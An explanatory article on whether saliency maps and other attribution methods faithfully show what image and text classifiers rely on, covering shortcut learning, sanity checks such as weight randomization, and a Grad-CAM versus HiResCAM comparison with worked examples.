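# Explanations That Look Right When the Model Used Something Else

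## Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation of a machine-learning model's answer is an account of which parts of the input produced it, usually given as a coloured overlay on an image or highlighted words in a text. Developers, doctors and auditors use such explanations to check whether a model decides on proper grounds, because accuracy alone does not show this. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) lists some well-known failures: image classifiers that recognized a horse by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, or a wolf by the snow behind it, and a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays. Such models still score well in testing because test images often contain the same tags and markers as the training images.

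A cue is any property of the input that an answer depends on. Task evidence is the part of the input that should decide the answer, such as the animal in an animal photograph. A shortcut predicts the label without being evidence for it, such as a copyright tag that happens to accompany horses in the training data.

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of mugs from photographs of bowls. Every mug in the training photographs has a price tag and no bowl does, so the classifier learns to answer "mug" whenever it finds a tag. When a user asks why it answered "mug" for a new photograph, the explanation software highlights the mug. The explanation looks right, but the classifier would have given the same answer for a tagged bowl.

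The example is invented, but researchers have documented both parts of it. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, recounts an experiment with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. A handwritten label stuck to an object made CLIP answer with the word on the label, whatever the object was. In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) report a misleading overlay. They trained classifiers to answer "tench", a kind of fish, whenever a yellow square appeared on the image. When they added the square to a photograph of a harvester, the overlay highlighted the hay instead of the square. That overlay might have made a user suspicious, because hay is an odd reason to see a fish, but the overlay on the mug would not.

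### Two standards for one explanation

An attribution gives each pixel or word a score for how much it mattered to the answer. The scores can be drawn over an image as a heatmap, also called a saliency map. A rationale is a set of words or an image region that a person or a model gives as the reason for an answer. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (Resck, Raimundo and Poco, 2024) gives "great movie" as a typical human rationale for a positive film review.

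An attribution can be good in two quite different ways. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as "how convincing the interpretation is to humans" and faithfulness as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". In practice, researchers measure plausibility as agreement with what a person would give as the reason. Some papers use "alignment" for plausibility, and many use "fidelity" for faithfulness.

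Jacovi and Goldberg took both terms from earlier work. They added the demand that researchers evaluate the two properties separately, since many papers had reported one as if it were the other. They also objected to having people assess faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. They argued that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in that situation.

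*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) makes the same separation in a benchmark of seven text datasets with human-marked rationales. One group of scores measures how well an explanation agrees with the human marks. Another measures how the prediction changes when the words the explanation highlights are removed, or when only those words are kept. DeYoung and colleagues note that agreement with the human marks does not establish that the model relied on those words.

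One defense of plausibility is that users mostly want to know when to trust an answer, and a sensible-looking explanation might be a fair sign of a correct one. Jacovi and Goldberg concede that this can work, imagining a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights would help users make better decisions, although they have nothing to do with how the model decides. This benefit depends on the correlation between plausibility and correctness, which can be fragile. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) measured how strongly explanations of X-ray findings concentrated on the relevant part of the chest. The relation between plausibility and correctness varied between hospitals, and for the convolutional network it reversed.

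### How attribution methods compute their scores

Write f(x) for the model's score for the class it predicted on input x, and xᵢ for the value of pixel i. The simplest attribution is the input gradient:

sᵢ = |∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ|

The gradient at pixel i measures how fast the class score would change if that pixel changed by a tiny amount. It can miss a cue that contributed to the score if strengthening the cue further has no effect. Suppose the mug score is f = min(t, 1), where t is the brightness of a tag in the image, so the score stops rising once t reaches 1. A tag of brightness 2 then has a gradient of zero, even though the tag alone produced the score.

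Integrated gradients deal with this problem by starting from a baseline x′, an input that stands for "nothing there", and adding up the gradients along the straight path from the baseline to the real input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. For the tag of brightness 2 and a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The integral is therefore 0.5, and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in the score. In general, the attributions of all pixels add up to f(x) − f(x′). They also depend on the baseline, and a pixel whose value equals its baseline value gets exactly zero. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) uses the average colour of the dataset as the baseline and approximates the integral with 64 steps. With that baseline,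 a tag of exactly the average colour would not appear in the heatmap even if the classifier used nothing else.

LIME and SHAP need no gradients. LIME divides the image into a few dozen patches of similar colour, hides random selections of them and records the class score each time. It then fits a linear formula to those records, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and uses each patch's coefficient as its attribution. SHAP treats the patches as players in a cooperative game in which the class score is the payoff. A patch's attribution is the average change in the class score when it joins the others, taken over all the orders in which the patches could join. Because 32 patches have more than four billion subsets, the software uses a sample; Dembinsky and colleagues draw 512. Both methods give every pixel in a patch the same score, so when a tag falls in the same patch as the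 mug's handle, the handle is highlighted along with the tag.

All four methods compute a well-defined quantity from the function f. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) points out that the step that needs justifying is calling that quantity "importance".

### What the model uses and what the explanation shows

A model may decide on task evidence or on a shortcut, and its explanation may show either. That gives four combinations.

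| | Explanation shows task evidence | Explanation shows the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| **Model uses task evidence** | Plausible and faithful | False alarm: neither plausible nor faithful |
| **Model uses the shortcut** | Hidden shortcut: plausible but unfaithful | Exposed shortcut: faithful but not plausible |

Explanations that look right when the model used something else, as in the tagged mug example, belong in the lower-left cell. They are dangerous because nothing in them gives the reader a reason to check them.

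Attribution methods often give faithful explanations, whether or not those explanations look plausible. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021) trained networks on synthetic images of letters and boxes. In one setting only the letter decided the label, and in another only a box did. Most of the ten methods they tried located the deciding object reasonably well on average, though all of them sometimes failed. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network whose training images for one class had a marker in the corner. The network scored 98% on marked test images and 63% on clean ones, so it plainly used the marker. On the marked images, the strongest input gradient was in that corner 96% of the time.

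Even when an explanation exposes a shortcut, the reader has to recognize it as one. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) discusses networks that detected a respiratory infection from chest X-rays. Their heatmaps faithfully highlighted the laterality markers, which distinguish left from right on the film, but they highlighted cloudy lung tissue in the same way. Readers needed outside knowledge to tell the spurious feature from the genuine one.

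The clearest evidence for the false alarm comes from Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on photographs without watermarks, then added a watermark to test photographs. All five attribution methods gave the watermarked area raised importance, although no network could have learned to associate the mark with either animal. This evidence is imperfect because the unfamiliar watermarks affected the networks slightly. Their ranking accuracy (the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance) fell from 0.90 without watermarks to 0.87 when half the images had one. A second group of networks had seen watermarks equally often on cats and dogs during training. They scored 0.89 on both kinds of test set, and the heatmaps still highlighted the watermark. A developer who trusted those heatmaps would try to remove a shortcut that the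 network had never learned.

A real model can fall in different rows of the table for different inputs. Kim and colleagues give the example of a network that identifies a baseball bat by the glove when a hitter is in the picture, and by the bat itself otherwise. A heatmap over the bat would then be faithful for photographs without a hitter and unfaithful for photographs with one.

The table omits cases in which a heatmap marks the correct location but doesn't show which property the network used there. Zhou and colleagues altered bird photographs by blurring a region or shifting its hue, so that only the alteration predicted the label. A heatmap over the altered region correctly marks where the network found its cue. But if that region covers the bird, a user will assume that the network used the plumage or the beak, when it responded to a tint. A heatmap has only one score per pixel and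 can't show that the hue was the reason. The colour shortcut in Dembinsky and colleagues' test images is harder still to show in a heatmap, because a faint tint covers the entire picture and there is no specific location to highlight.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, studied text classifiers in which one component selects some words and another predicts the label from those words only. The selected words count as a faithful explanation by construction, because the predictor receives nothing else. But the first component can convey the label through the positions of the words it selects rather than through their meaning. To test this, they gave a separate network only the positions of the selected words. For one system, this network predicted the decisions on film reviews 69% of the time, where chance is 50%. This shows that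 the positions contained information the original predictor could have used, though, as Jacovi and Goldberg note, it does not prove that the predictor used it.

### Scores for plausibility

The common plausibility scores compare an attribution with a region or a set of words that a person has marked. Let M be the marked pixels and S the highlighted ones, which usually means all pixels whose attribution exceeds some threshold. Intersection over union is

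IoU = |M ∩ S| / |M ∪ S|

It equals 1 when the two sets are identical and 0 when they do not overlap. *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) adds two one-sided versions: the fraction of M that the attribution covers, |M ∩ S| / |M|, and the fraction of S that lies inside M, |M ∩ S| / |S|. These are, respectively, recall and precision in classification.

The pointing game, which needs no threshold, measures the share of images in which the highest-scoring pixel falls inside M. Its results can differ sharply from IoU. In Zhang, Jiang and colleagues' *Saliency-Bench* (2023), Grad-CAM, which draws coarse heatmaps from a network's last convolutional layer, had an average IoU of only 0.12 on X-rays of luggage but a pointing-game score of 70%. On photographs of everyday objects, its IoU was 0.50 but its pointing-game score was 22%.

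Dembinsky and colleagues use the share of attribution inside the mask, which they call Importance Mass:

IM = (sum of |sᵢ| over the pixels in M) / (sum of |sᵢ| over all pixels)

A completely flat heatmap scores the fraction of the image that the object's mask covers, so a score of 0.4 means little when the object covers 40% of the image.

The usual score for text is token F1, where a token is a word or part of a word. The formula is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, both computed over tokens. In *BAGEL*, Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022) use token F1 to measure plausibility but argue against calling the result accuracy, because an explanation that matches human reasons may not contain the model's reasons.

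In the mug example, an annotator traces the mug's outline, including the tag, to make a mask of 20 pixels, four of which are the tag. The heatmap also highlights 20 pixels: the 16 mug pixels around the tag and four pixels of table. The two sets share 16 pixels and together cover 20 + 20 − 16 = 24, so the IoU is 16/24, or 0.67, which is very good by the standards of the Saliency-Bench results. If we replace a classifier that recognizes mugs by their shape with the one that uses only the tag, but keep the same photograph, mask and heatmap, the IoU is still 0.67. A faithful heatmap for the second classifier would highlight only the four tag pixels and score 4/20, or 0.2.

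The same thing happens with highlighted words. Suppose a person marks five words of a film review as the reason for a positive label, and the software highlights five words, four of which are the same. Precision and recall are both 4/5, so F1 is 0.8. Individual human annotators matched the majority about as well on film reviews in ERASER, averaging 0.80. If the review also ends with the tag "staff pick" and the classifier reads only that tag, F1 is still 0.8 when the software highlights the same five words, because F1 compares them only with the words the person marked.

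The model enters these formulas only through S, so if an attribution method returns the same highlights for two models, both get the same score, however differently they work. Boggust and colleagues read a high IoU on a correct answer as a sign that the model was right in a way that matches human reasoning, and they treat the faithfulness of the heatmap as a separate problem. That reading would be false for the tag-reading classifier. A deeper difficulty, according to Kim and colleagues, is that comparison with an expected region becomes unreliable exactly when a model relies on something unexpected, and finding such models is one of the main reasons for drawing heatmaps.

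The fraction used in Importance Mass can also test faithfulness if it is computed over different pixels. Zhou and colleagues score heatmaps this way, summing over the pixels the model is known to use instead of the pixels a person would mark. On the tagged mug, those are the four pixels of the tag, and the heatmap that scored 0.67 would score zero. This test requires knowing the true cue in advance, and for an ordinary dataset nobody has a list of the shortcuts a model might have found.

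## Heatmaps that follow the image instead of the model

A heatmap can outline the object in a photograph because the attribution method copied the object's edges or bright pixels from the input. With such a method, the classifier that reads only the price tag would get a heatmap showing a clear mug, and so would a classifier with random weights. An edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, draws such outlines without any model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared an edge detector's output with heatmaps from common attribution methods and found that some of the heatmaps looked very similar to it.

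### Multiplying by the input

One widely used attribution, input × gradient, multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's own value:

sᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ

Integrated gradients contain a similar factor, (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), which equals the pixel's value when the baseline is black. Suppose a model is equally sensitive to every pixel of a photograph, with a gradient of 0.5 everywhere. A white pixel of value 0.9 gets an attribution of 0.45, and a dark pixel of value 0.1 gets 0.05. The heatmap is a dimmed copy of the photograph. A white mug on a dark table stands out, although the model is equally sensitive to both.

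Adebayo and colleagues considered a linear model, f(x) = w · x. Its gradient is w for every image, so random weights give a heatmap of noise. Input × gradient gives wᵢxᵢ, which with random weights is a noisy version of the image. They also multiplied images by random vectors in place of gradients, and the structure of the image dominated the products. The effect was strongest for sparse images such as handwritten digits on black. The background pixels in these images are zero, so their attributions are also zero and the heatmap can highlight only the digit.

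The multiplication makes sense because, in a linear model, wᵢxᵢ is exactly what pixel i adds to the score, and a bright pixel may add more than a dark one. But someone looking at the heatmap cannot tell how much of the outline comes from the weights and how much from the photograph.

### Backward passes that partly rebuild the image

Guided backpropagation and deconvolution draw much cleaner pictures than the plain gradient. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explained why in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. Most image networks consist of units that output max(u, 0), where u is the unit's input; these are called ReLU units. To compute a gradient, the software works backwards from the class score through these units. If R is the value that arrives at a unit from above, the methods differ in when they pass R on and when they replace it with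 zero:

| Method | Passes R on only if |
|---|---|
| Gradient | u > 0 |
| Deconvolution | R > 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | u > 0 and R > 0 |

Nie and colleagues proved that in a small convolutional network with random weights, guided backpropagation returns approximately the input image, whichever class the user wants explained. A convolutional layer compares each small patch p of the image with many filters, and a filter w fires when w · p > 0. Guided backpropagation adds up the filters that fired and drops those with a negative connection to the class score. All the filters that fired point to the patch's side of the space. Their other components cancel, and the average contribution is

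E[w × 1(w · p > 0)] = (c / √(2π)) × p / ‖p‖

where c is the standard deviation of the random weights and 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The result is a scaled copy of the patch, and the patches together make up the image. The plain gradient keeps the negative connections, which cancel the positive ones on average and leave noise.

A good copy needs fewer filters when the filters are small. In the experiments, a convolutional network with 64 filters gave a clearer picture than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units. Deconvolution gave noise in the simplest network but a recognizable picture once Nie and colleagues added max-pooling, which keeps only the largest output in each small window. That output usually comes from a unit that fired, so pooling restores the missing condition u > 0.

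In a trained network the copy is only partial, because trained filters respond to particular patterns, especially edges, and patches without those patterns drop out. The background disappears and the object stays, which makes the heatmap look even more like an explanation. Nie and colleagues tested this on VGG-16, a 16-layer photograph classifier, by drawing heatmaps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 images. The heatmaps for the two classes differed far more when made with gradients than with guided backpropagation or deconvolution. In another test, they altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. Guided backpropagation still produced nearly the same outline of the panda.

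### Randomizing the weights and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues turned this kind of observation into two general tests. In the weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down layer by layer, and compared each new heatmap with the original. They also randomized single layers on their own. In the label test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. If its heatmaps still look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the heatmaps cannot be showing what that second network learned about the labels.

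Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, which is a large photograph classifier, and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed substantially in both tests. Heatmaps from guided backpropagation and from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation, stayed the same even after the researchers had randomized every layer. In the label test, guided backpropagation still gave positive importance to most of a handwritten zero.

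Integrated gradients and input × gradient gave intermediate results. In their heatmaps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized. The ranking of pixels by absolute attribution stayed similar to the original, but the correlation for signed attributions fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that looking at a heatmap is a poor way to tell a trained network from a random one.

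A heatmap can change a great deal when the model's weights are randomized and still show the image's edges. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients for many noisy copies of the image, also passes the weight test, but the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes its map for a randomized network as a noisy edge detector. Adebayo and colleagues show how such edges arise in a single convolutional layer, where the gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter weights and on which of the neighbouring ReLU units are active. The pattern of active units, and therefore the gradient, is constant across a uniform area and changes at an edge.

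### Objections to the tests

One objection is that integrated gradients pass the weight test when the signs are kept, as they did in work by Sundararajan and Taly that Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) cite in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Adebayo and colleagues' own signed correlations agree with this. But they were worried about what an analyst sees, and in their pictures the digit remained recognizable even when positive and negative importance had different colours.

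Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of images. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a correct heatmap for a trained network and a heatmap for a random one may both fall on it. They made images with a digit and sometimes an added shape, then trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and neither heatmap resembled that of a random network. They also joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only one photograph determined the label, and the heatmaps highlighted that photograph. Nie and colleagues' theory allows for these results, since a trained network can filter out patches it doesn't use. However, Yona and Greenfeld show only example heatmaps and give no score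 over many images.

Binder and colleagues objected to using the tests to rank methods. A common measure of how similar two heatmaps A and B are, the structural similarity index, contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If a method returns random noise, the covariance is zero and the index is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. The test therefore favours noisy methods. It also expects too much change, because randomizing the upper layers leaves the lower ones trained, and regions that activate them strongly will probably still dominate the output. In ResNet-34, a network with connections that bypass some layers, the class scores before and after randomizing a layer remained clearly correlated. A faithful heatmap should then stay similar. This argument has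 less force once every layer is random, and guided backpropagation still gave the same heatmaps at that stage.

Binder and colleagues also blurred the patches that each method ranked highest in 1,000 photographs and measured how far the class score fell. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient, input × gradient and integrated gradients. This may be weaker evidence for guided backpropagation than it seems, because blurring destroys edges and a map of edges will mark the patches that suffer most. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the results of such tests depend on how the image is altered.

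None of these critics defends a method whose heatmaps don't depend on the model. Binder and colleagues accept the weight test as a yes-or-no check, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* calls it the bare minimum. Passing it shows only that something in the heatmap depends on the weights, not that the heatmap marks the cue the model used.

### The tag on the horse photographs

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) provides the best-known evidence that heatmaps can expose a shortcut. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the class score among the units of the layer below in proportion to their contributions, then repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels. Adebayo and colleagues note that one variant, LRP-ε, is equivalent to input × gradient in ReLU networks without bias terms.

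Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. One was a fine-tuned deep network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that applies a linear rule to a summary of local image features. They recognized horses about equally well. On a horse photograph with a copyright tag in the lower left corner, the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap concentrated on the tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and apparently nobody had noticed. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognized the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier changed its answer from car to horse.

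### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Clark and colleagues asked whether the heatmap would have highlighted such a tag anyway. Their experiment with cats and dogs included the networks already described, which had not learned a watermark shortcut, and others that had. They used 4,800 photographs of each animal to make three versions of the dataset. In the 80/20 version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a light, translucent logo near the top. In the 50/50 version, half of each class had the logo, and in the third version, none did. They trained 25 networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC).

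| Trained on | Tested on 80/20 | Tested on 50/50 | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 50/50 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The drop from 0.92 to 0.79 shows that the 80/20 networks relied on the watermark. Clark and colleagues then drew heatmaps for every test photograph with and without the logo, and computed the relative importance of the watermarked area:

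RIW = (average importance of the watermark's pixels) / (average importance of all pixels)

They set out what each explanation would predict. If heatmaps respond to informative features, RIW should be much higher for the 80/20 networks than for the others. A 50/50 network might still use the watermark to cancel its effect on the animal's pixels, which is called suppression. Its RIW would then be higher than that of a network that never saw a watermark. If novelty matters most, only the networks trained without watermarks should give high values. If heatmaps respond to salience, meaning brightness and sharp edges, RIW should rise whenever the watermark is present, however the network was trained. They also allowed for a mixture of these causes, or for none of them.

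The RIW columns below give averages for cat photographs with the watermark. Gradient SHAP is a sampling method related to integrated gradients, and LRP-αβ treats positive and negative contributions separately.

| Method | RIW, 80/20 networks | RIW, 50/50 networks | RIW, no-watermark networks | Variance explained by presence of watermark | Variance explained by its being informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
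| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 64% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 63% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 | 67% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 | 54% | 3% |

Without the watermark, RIW was close to 1 for nearly all methods and networks. An edge filter, which uses no network, scored 1.79 on the same watermarked cat images. Placing the logo at random positions gave similar results.

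The column for presence covers all three groups of networks, while the column for informativeness compares only the 80/20 and 50/50 groups. Within those two groups, presence explained 61 to 70% of the variation. The figures of 2 to 3% still slightly understate the effect of informativeness, because half of the pooled photographs had no watermark, which left less variation for training to explain. The average increases are easier to interpret. Adding the logo to a cat photograph raised RIW under integrated gradients by 0.78 for the 80/20 networks and 0.69 for the 50/50 networks. Under LRP-αβ, the increases were 1.10 and 0.79. So LRP-αβ did reflect the shortcut to some extent, but a developer normally has only one network and no 50/50 counterpart for comparison.

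Novelty had a larger effect than informativeness. The networks that had never seen a watermark gave it the most importance, and Clark and colleagues accept that salience is not the only cause. Some of this importance may be faithful, since an unfamiliar bright shape can change the score of an individual photograph. AUROC can hide such changes because it summarizes the whole test set.

### Inverted colours and lightness

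To separate brightness from edges, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colour coding reversed, so that 1 stood for the darkest value and 0 for the brightest. The photographs contained the same information, and the networks performed about as well as before. But adding the watermark now lowered RIW under gradient SHAP and LRP-ε for all three groups of networks, and under integrated gradients for the two groups that had trained with watermarks. Multiplying by the input would produce this result, because the bright logo now had small pixel values. Adding the watermark still raised RIW under deconvolution, LRP-αβ and the edge filter.

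The reversal shows that a heatmap can hide a real shortcut. The 80/20 networks still depended on the watermark under the new coding, and their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.78 on the 50/50 photographs. But three of the five methods gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark.

The lightness study used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, which the networks received as separate channels for hue, lightness and saturation. In one version, Clark and colleagues darkened half the animals and lightened half the vehicles. In a balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter, and in a baseline version, they gave all images the same distribution of lightness. Networks trained on the first version scored 0.97 on similar images and 0.64 on balanced ones, so they had learned to use lightness. Four methods gave the lightness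 channel more importance in bright images and less in dark ones, whether or not lightness had predicted the label in training. Only deconvolution gave lightness extra importance in both dark and bright images when the networks had learned to use it, and not otherwise, as a faithful method should.

### What this leaves of the horse discovery

Clark and colleagues' results undermine the inference that the heatmap highlighted the tag in the horse photographs because the classifier had learned to use it. The heatmap might have highlighted a light tag with sharp edges anyway. The classifier clearly did use the tag as a shortcut, because removing and adding it changed the classifier's answers, and that evidence does not depend on a heatmap.

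Lapuschkin and colleagues' comparison also gives some evidence that salience is not the whole explanation. On the same tagged photograph, the deep network's heatmap showed the horse and rider, and removing the tag changed neither the network's answer nor its heatmap. If salience alone determined the heatmaps, the tag should have stood out for both classifiers. The comparison is imperfect because the two classifiers needed different LRP rules, and the rule for the Fisher vector classifier spread importance evenly over small regions. Clark and colleagues also did not test a Fisher vector classifier.

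Lapuschkin and colleagues also sorted large numbers of heatmaps into clusters and found that the deep network recognized some aeroplanes by the padding that made the images square. The padding was mostly plain blue sky, and changing it strongly affected the network's output. Edges can hardly explain this case, because the padding was nearly uniform.

Clark and colleagues used one standard type of convolutional network for each study and five attribution methods, but not the plain gradient or Grad-CAM, which had done best in Adebayo and colleagues' tests. They kept the software's default settings, arguing that tuning a method would require knowing the right regions in advance. They also took absolute values, which discard the difference between a watermark that pushes the answer towards "dog" and one that pushes it either way. Adebayo and colleagues had found that the signs distinguished a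 trained network from a random one under integrated gradients. Because Clark and colleagues did not control the animals in the photographs, they cannot rule out that the cats and dogs received as much importance as the watermark.

Results were more encouraging in other experiments where the image contained both a relevant and an irrelevant object. Yona and Greenfeld's heatmaps moved from the digit to the shape when the task changed, and most of the methods that Kim and colleagues tried on synthetic letters and boxes located the relevant object on average. It is unclear whether the simpler images or the different methods explain why these results differ from those for the cats and dogs.

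## The right region but the wrong property

A heatmap can mark exactly the pixels a network relied on without showing which property of those pixels mattered, as with Zhou and colleagues' altered bird photographs. Suppose one classifier recognizes mugs by the handle and outline, and another by a speckled glaze. Covering the mug would make both fail, so a heatmap over the mug is correct for both. But the glaze classifier would also call a speckled bowl a mug, and a user couldn't tell that from its heatmap.

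A very fine heatmap might help show whether the model used the mug's outline or its glaze, because the outline follows the mug's edges and the glaze lies between them. In practice, many heatmaps are too coarse to separate the two. Even a sharp outline is weak evidence that the model used the mug's shape, because some methods draw one for a network with random weights.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows two heatmaps of the same photograph, one for the evidence that it contains a Siberian husky and one for the evidence that it contains a transverse flute. They look essentially the same. Someone who saw only the husky map would probably find it convincing, and Rudin complains that papers tend to print only the map for the correct class. She accepts that heatmaps can show which parts of an image a network ignores, but they don't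 show how it uses the rest. She recommends using models whose calculations people can follow directly.

One photograph cannot show how often this happens, and the method used to draw the maps may be part of the cause. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) presents a method designed to distinguish between classes. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM marks the cat when the user selects "tiger cat" and the dog when the user selects "boxer". A map can separate the two animals because they are in different places, but it may not separate the mug's outline from its glaze, because both are on the same object.

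### How Grad-CAM can mark an unused place

Grad-CAM starts from the feature maps of a network's last convolutional layer. Each feature map Aᵏ is a small grid that records how strongly one filter responds at each position. In VGG-16 the grid has 14 × 14 cells for an image of 224 × 224 pixels, so one cell stands for a block of 16 × 16 pixels. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, the average gradient of the class score y over all Z positions, and then adds up the weighted maps:

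αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to show only what raises the score. The software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image.

The averaging step discards information about position. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed leaving it out and multiplying each activation by the gradient at its own position:

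H = Σₖ (∂y/∂Aᵏ) ⊙ Aᵏ

where ⊙ means multiplication position by position. Suppose a network has one feature map with two positions, and a final layer that gives the left position a weight of 4 and the right position a weight of 0.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 3 |
| True weight | 4 | 0 |
| HiResCAM (activation × true weight) | 8 | 0 |
| Average weight | 2 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM (activation × average weight) | 4 | 6 |

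The class score is 4 × 2 + 0 × 3 = 8, all of it from the left. But Grad-CAM is brightest on the right, where no change to the activation would affect the score.

The two methods agree when a network averages each feature map over all positions and then applies one fully connected layer, as ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet do. Every position in a feature map then has the same weight, so averaging the gradients doesn't change them. With true weights of 2 and 2 in the example, both methods correctly give (4, 6). Grad-CAM therefore draws the same map for a network that uses both positions and for one that ignores the right-hand position.

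Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM marks the positions that raise the score in any network with a single fully connected layer after the last convolution. Neither method has this guarantee for networks that end in several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16.

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested the problem on a trained version of VGG-16, modified so that the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, could not affect the answer. The network still correctly classified 66.5% of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, compared with 71.5% without the restriction. They then made 100 test images, each joining two photographs of the same kind of animal, with one animal in the visible part and the other in the unseen strip. To measure how much of a map lay in the strip, they divided the square root of the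 sum of its squared values there by the same quantity for the entire map.

Grad-CAM scored 23% on this measure and HiResCAM scored zero. A flat map would score 49%, so Grad-CAM favoured the visible part, but a user would still see highlights in a strip that had no influence. EigenCAM, a related method, scored 52%, slightly worse than a flat map. HiResCAM had the opposite fault. It left the bottom 61% of the image blank, but some pixels there could affect the answer because each cell of the last feature map draws on a wide area of the image.

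The averaging error can make a heatmap look better. Draelos and Carin altered a ResNet-34 so that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM would produce different maps, then showed crowd workers 250 pairs of them. For most kinds of object, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. For sofas, they judged the Grad-CAM map more focused in 80% of answers and the HiResCAM map in 13%. Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly better with the objects' outlines, with an average IoU of 0.32 against 0.29. A developer who chose the method whose maps best fit the object would therefore choose Grad-CAM, which is less faithful to this network. The error can also make a network look worse. On chest CT scans, Grad-CAM gave the impression that a network had found lung abnormalities by using the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM marked the lungs.

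HiResCAM shows which locations contributed to the score, but not which property the model detected there. In the worked example, it correctly assigns the score of 8 to the left position, but the activation of 2 there could come from a filter that responds to handles or one that responds to speckles.

### Shortcuts that cover the object or the entire image

A heatmap can reveal when a model relies on a copyright tag in the corner of a horse photograph, because a faithful heatmap would highlight the tag instead of the horse. A shortcut based on the object's colour is harder to detect this way, because a faithful heatmap would highlight the object itself.

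*Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) demonstrates this with coloured handwritten digits. In the training images each digit has its own colour, and in the test images the colours no longer match. A simple network classified 100% of the training images correctly but only 23% of the test images, so it had mostly learned the colours. When it misclassified a zero in the nines' colour as a nine, Grad-CAM highlighted the pixels of the zero. A user could see from this that the network had looked at the digit, but not why it was wrong.

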